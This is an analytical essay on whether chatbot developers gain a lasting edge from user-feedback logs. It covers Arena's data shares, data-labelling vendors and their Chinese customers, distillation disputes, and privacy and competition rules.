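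Diminishing returns also slow the loop as a whole. If each doubling of a developer's feedback improves its model enough to attract 5% more users, those users add 5% more feedback. That is only about 7% of another doubling, so the next round attracts 0.35% more users. The loop would keep growing by itself only if each doubling of feedback at least doubled the number of users.

There is little evidence on how many users a better model attracts. Meta did not report return visits for the models it trained on heart reactions, and OpenAI had to withdraw the GPT-4o update that reportedly brought people back. People also choose a chatbot for its price or because it is already on their phone, so a developer can gain users without any feedback.

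Very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using the chatbot, would be the hardest for rivals to copy, but they are also hard for the log's owner to use. Han and colleagues found that their method worked for several kinds of user reaction, though they caution that these long-term signals can be much harder to model.

### Arena as a test case

Outsiders rarely know how much feedback each developer has. Arena is an exception, because it publishes statistics on its battles. *The Leaderboard Illusion* used these and other records to estimate how much of Arena's data each developer had received. Several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

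| Models | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 20.4% |
| Google's | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models, including those above | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

The shares can overlap, since each battle involves two models and the same prompt can go to two developers. The differences were still large, and the researchers identified several causes. One was that Arena showed some models far more often than others. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller developer, was 3.3%.

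Some developers also tested many unreleased versions at once. Meta had 27 on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. When Cohere's researchers tested three unreleased versions instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Developers that ran their own models received every prompt sent to those models. Those whose models ran on someone else's servers often had to use public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data involving their models.

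To measure the effect of the Arena data, the researchers trained a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters on three mixtures of examples. They changed only the proportion that came from Arena and kept the amount of training the same. They used GPT-4o to compare the resulting models' answers with those of a similar-sized Llama model on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

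| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 30% added 19.2 points, while raising it from 30% to 70% added only 7.2. The models learned by imitating answers rather than from a reward model trained on votes, so the experiment shows the value of having prompts and answers like Arena's more than the value of its visitors' judgements.

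Among other objections, Arena said that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human labels, so a gain there doesn't show that a model would rise on Arena itself. The researchers had chosen Arena-Hard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation describes models in general and might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena's prompts. Arena's objection is therefore reasonable. A real gain on the site remains plausible, though, because the researchers found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, so recent prompts would give a developer some idea of later ones.

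Arena also said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's data, not 8.8%. Most of this gap comes from a difference in which models were counted, since the study's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%. Arena said that showing the best models more often improves the experience for visitors, and that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed. It promised to state that rule explicitly and to mark retired models.

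The researchers concluded from the flat MMLU scores that the gains were specific to Arena. But MMLU tests knowledge, so it is a poor measure of whether a model has improved at open-ended requests. Another set of real conversations would have been a better check. The study is good evidence that data from one group of users helps a model serve similar requests. It is weaker evidence that such data gives a developer a lasting advantage, partly because Arena's organisers can change who receives the data, whereas rivals can't expect to get access to a company's private log.

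### What rivals can use instead

A developer without a large log has several substitutes, though most leave something out:

| What a log provides | A rival's substitute | What the rival still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Current prompts | Public conversations, prompts written by experts | This month's requests from the leader's customers |
| Reactions to answers | Open data sets, paid comparisons, AI feedback | The judgement of the person who asked |
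| Live tests | Arena, recruited testers | Enough traffic to detect small changes |
| Accepted code | Automatic tests, simulated tasks | Whether programmers keep the code |
| Return visits | None that works well | A long record of what users did next |

Skywork's and NVIDIA's results show that open data sets and AI feedback can produce strong reward models without a large chatbot audience, and tasks that can be checked automatically need no human reactions. These methods work best where users are poor judges, such as on whether code has a hidden flaw. A feedback log keeps more of its value for tone, everyday advice and other matters where users know what they want.

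Even companies with enormous logs buy data from outside. Huxiu's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026), a survey of the people in charge of data at Chinese AI companies, reports that over the past year and a half ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has moved from relying on its own traffic and basic in-house labelling to buying large amounts of data at premium prices. Its apps produce huge numbers of user signals every day, and in the era of recommendation algorithms no company had less need to buy data. Huxiu attributes the change partly to the dwindling supply of new public text and a greater need for records of how people do their work. The purchases cover far more than preference data, so they don't show that ByteDance's logs are worthless, only that a company with one of the world's largest logs can still lack the data it most wants.

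The same vendors serve competing developers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarises financial documents that The Information obtained on Mercor, which hires professionals to train models. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. The newer companies can therefore hire from the same pool of experts without having a popular chatbot.

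A developer can still pay to keep some data to itself. Vendors sell training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and receives feedback. According to *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026), an exclusive environment costs four to five times as much as one the vendor can sell to others. That price favours rich developers, whether or not they have many users, and exclusivity doesn't stop another vendor from building something similar. Palazzolo, in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, argues that the vendors seem to have no lasting defence against competitors, and reports that Anthropic has tried many vendors.

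### Chinese developers and American vendors

In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* repeated an estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. The number comes from Forbes, which got it from two entrepreneurs in the industry, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes published it on 5 August and the executives had been estimating the size of the market. The figure is therefore a third-hand estimate, and it covers data labelling in general, with no separate figure for preference data.

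ChinaTalk, which covers Chinese technology and policy, published its own investigation on 11 November. It linked nine companies, including Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, to work for Chinese developers, though the kind of work and the strength of the evidence varied. This supports the claim that Chinese developers buy from American vendors, but not the $500 million figure.

Reported sales by individual vendors make up only a small part of that total. Roko's Basilisk puts AfterQuery's recurring revenue from Chinese customers at $50 million or more, and says Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers. Mercor's June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, so 2% would be about $40 million. Together, these come to roughly $90 million, less than a fifth of the estimated total. Either other vendors account for the rest, or the estimate is too high.

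Even if the $500 million figure is right, it averages $83 million for each of the six developers. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) estimates that each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on such services, about twelve times as much. Chinese developers also buy from vendors at home, so the true difference is probably smaller. They may also buy more from Mercor, which plans to open an office in Asia next year and wants more Chinese customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

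Bought data can bring large gains on the work it covers, without any log of users' conversations. EconoTimes reports that Mercor's specialists prepared 1,928 workplace tasks for training a version of Alibaba's Qwen model. After training, the model completed 27.3% of a separate 480 tasks on its first try, up from 16.1%. However, the result comes from Mercor, which sells the data, and the training data consisted of tasks rather than comparisons of responses.

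Dagher sees these sales as a danger to the American lead and wants the US government to restrict them. He says that four American companies have more than 75% of the market and that each has only a few large customers, which would make the restrictions easier to enforce than rules on chatbot users. If the government adopted his proposal, the law would keep Chinese developers from buying one substitute for a feedback log.

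### Who controls the labelling companies?

Vendors learn a lot about the developers they work for. They may see answers from unreleased models, instructions that describe the behaviour a developer wants, and orders for data that reveal where its current model is weak. A rival that controls a vendor might learn the same things.

AI Compendium (2025) reports that Meta paid $14 billion in 2025 for half of Scale AI, then one of the largest labelling companies. According to Buteau, in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, Reuters soon reported that Google planned to stop working with Scale because Meta's rivals feared that their plans and technical secrets could leak. Their fear is not evidence that Scale had passed anything on.

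Scale's customers could move to other vendors. *Feeding the machine* reports that Surge AI had already overtaken Scale, with more than $1 billion in annual revenue against Scale's $870 million. The Information's *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI* presented Meta's investment in Scale as a huge opportunity for Surge. The investment gave Meta a large labelling operation, but it also gave other developers a reason to leave Scale. An owner could shut rivals out more effectively by controlling several of the largest vendors, or by buying the only one that could supply a particular kind of expert.

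Developers can also lose control of the data they buy through theft. On 30 March 2026 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of data from Mercor. Kannegieter writes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the data was reportedly on sale for $1 million, less than the $1.5 million Mercor was then paying its contractors every day. Meta paused its work with Mercor within days and, according to 茄子, had not resumed it by July.

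Kannegieter concludes that America's advantage from specialised data is rapidly disappearing. The hack alone can't establish that, because it isn't clear how much of the stolen material was training data. But it shows that data can suddenly stop being exclusive, and a company's feedback log faces the same risk.

### Training on a rival's outputs

A developer can also get some of the benefits of a rival's log through distillation, which means sending prompts to the rival's stronger model and training its own model to imitate the answers. It can also use the rival's model as a source of AI feedback. If users' reactions made the rival's answers clearer, the developer's model can pick up some of that clarity even though the developer never sees the reactions. But the developer has to wait until the better model is available, and it doesn't learn what the rival's users asked or which experiments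 failed.

American developers' terms restrict the use of their models to build competing ones. Mahmood's testimony to a US House committee describes a February 2026 memo in which OpenAI accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using elaborate systems to copy American models' abilities. Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of the practice in September. In July, China's commerce ministry had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

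The broadest public evidence is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which AsiaOne published in November as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters found people using American models' outputs for training in increasingly sophisticated ways, but the documents can't show how much worse China's best models would be without these methods.

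An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The analysts in Osmonbekov's article also credit efficiency, because Chinese developers have had to do more with less computing power. News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026) calls both the extent of distillation and its effect on the technology race uncertain. The official's claim would most weaken the case for a lasting advantage, because it implies that rivals can copy much of what a leading developer has learned from its users and others.

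Distillation may become harder. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) treated it as one kind of misuse among many, and said that American companies had had mixed success in detecting and preventing misuse. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that by November both the US government and American developers were cracking down on the methods Chinese companies had relied on. Stricter checks make a product less convenient for legitimate customers, and they are particularly difficult for a developer with many users, which has to recognise an imitator's requests among those of millions of customers.

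### Consent, privacy and competition rules

Developers can train only on the logs that the law and their own terms allow. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, to use personal data, and people can object to some uses. By 2025 OpenAI was training on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless users opted out, but it excluded business customers' conversations by default.

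Anthropic moved closer to that policy in August 2025. It had previously left most consumer conversations out of training, but it began asking users of its free and paid personal plans whether to allow training on theirs. The notice had the setting switched on by default. Anthropic said it would keep conversations for up to five years if users agreed, and it exempted business customers.

Opt-outs do little to limit how much feedback a large developer can collect. If 30% of users refused, Meta would need 143 million messages instead of 100 million to collect its 100,000 hearts. Opt-outs matter more when they remove particular kinds of conversation. A log without business customers may contain many holiday plans and few contract reviews, which may be one reason developers with huge audiences still pay lawyers for feedback. Privacy rules can shrink a leading developer's log, but they also make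 it difficult to sell users' conversations, which can keep rivals from getting them.

In its 2023 review of foundation models, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority said that user feedback could give an advantage to companies that already had many users, but it left open how strong the effect would be.

The evidence is firmer for search engines. In 2024 a US federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and found that having much more user data than its rivals helped it improve its results. In September 2025 the judge ordered Google to share some of its search index and user-interaction data with qualified competitors. The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires Google to give other search engines access to data on queries and clicks.

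Search engines may depend more on user data than chatbots do. For a rare search, clicks from earlier users may be the best evidence of which page to show, and a small search engine may have none. A language model can apply what it learned from one question to many others, and its developer can use experts, AI judges and automatic tests as well as users. The search ruling is therefore evidence that user data can help protect a leader in search, but only a reason to look for the same effect in chatbots. Sharing user data would also be harder to arrange for chatbots, because a conversation about an illness or a divorce can identify someone even after the developer has removed their name.
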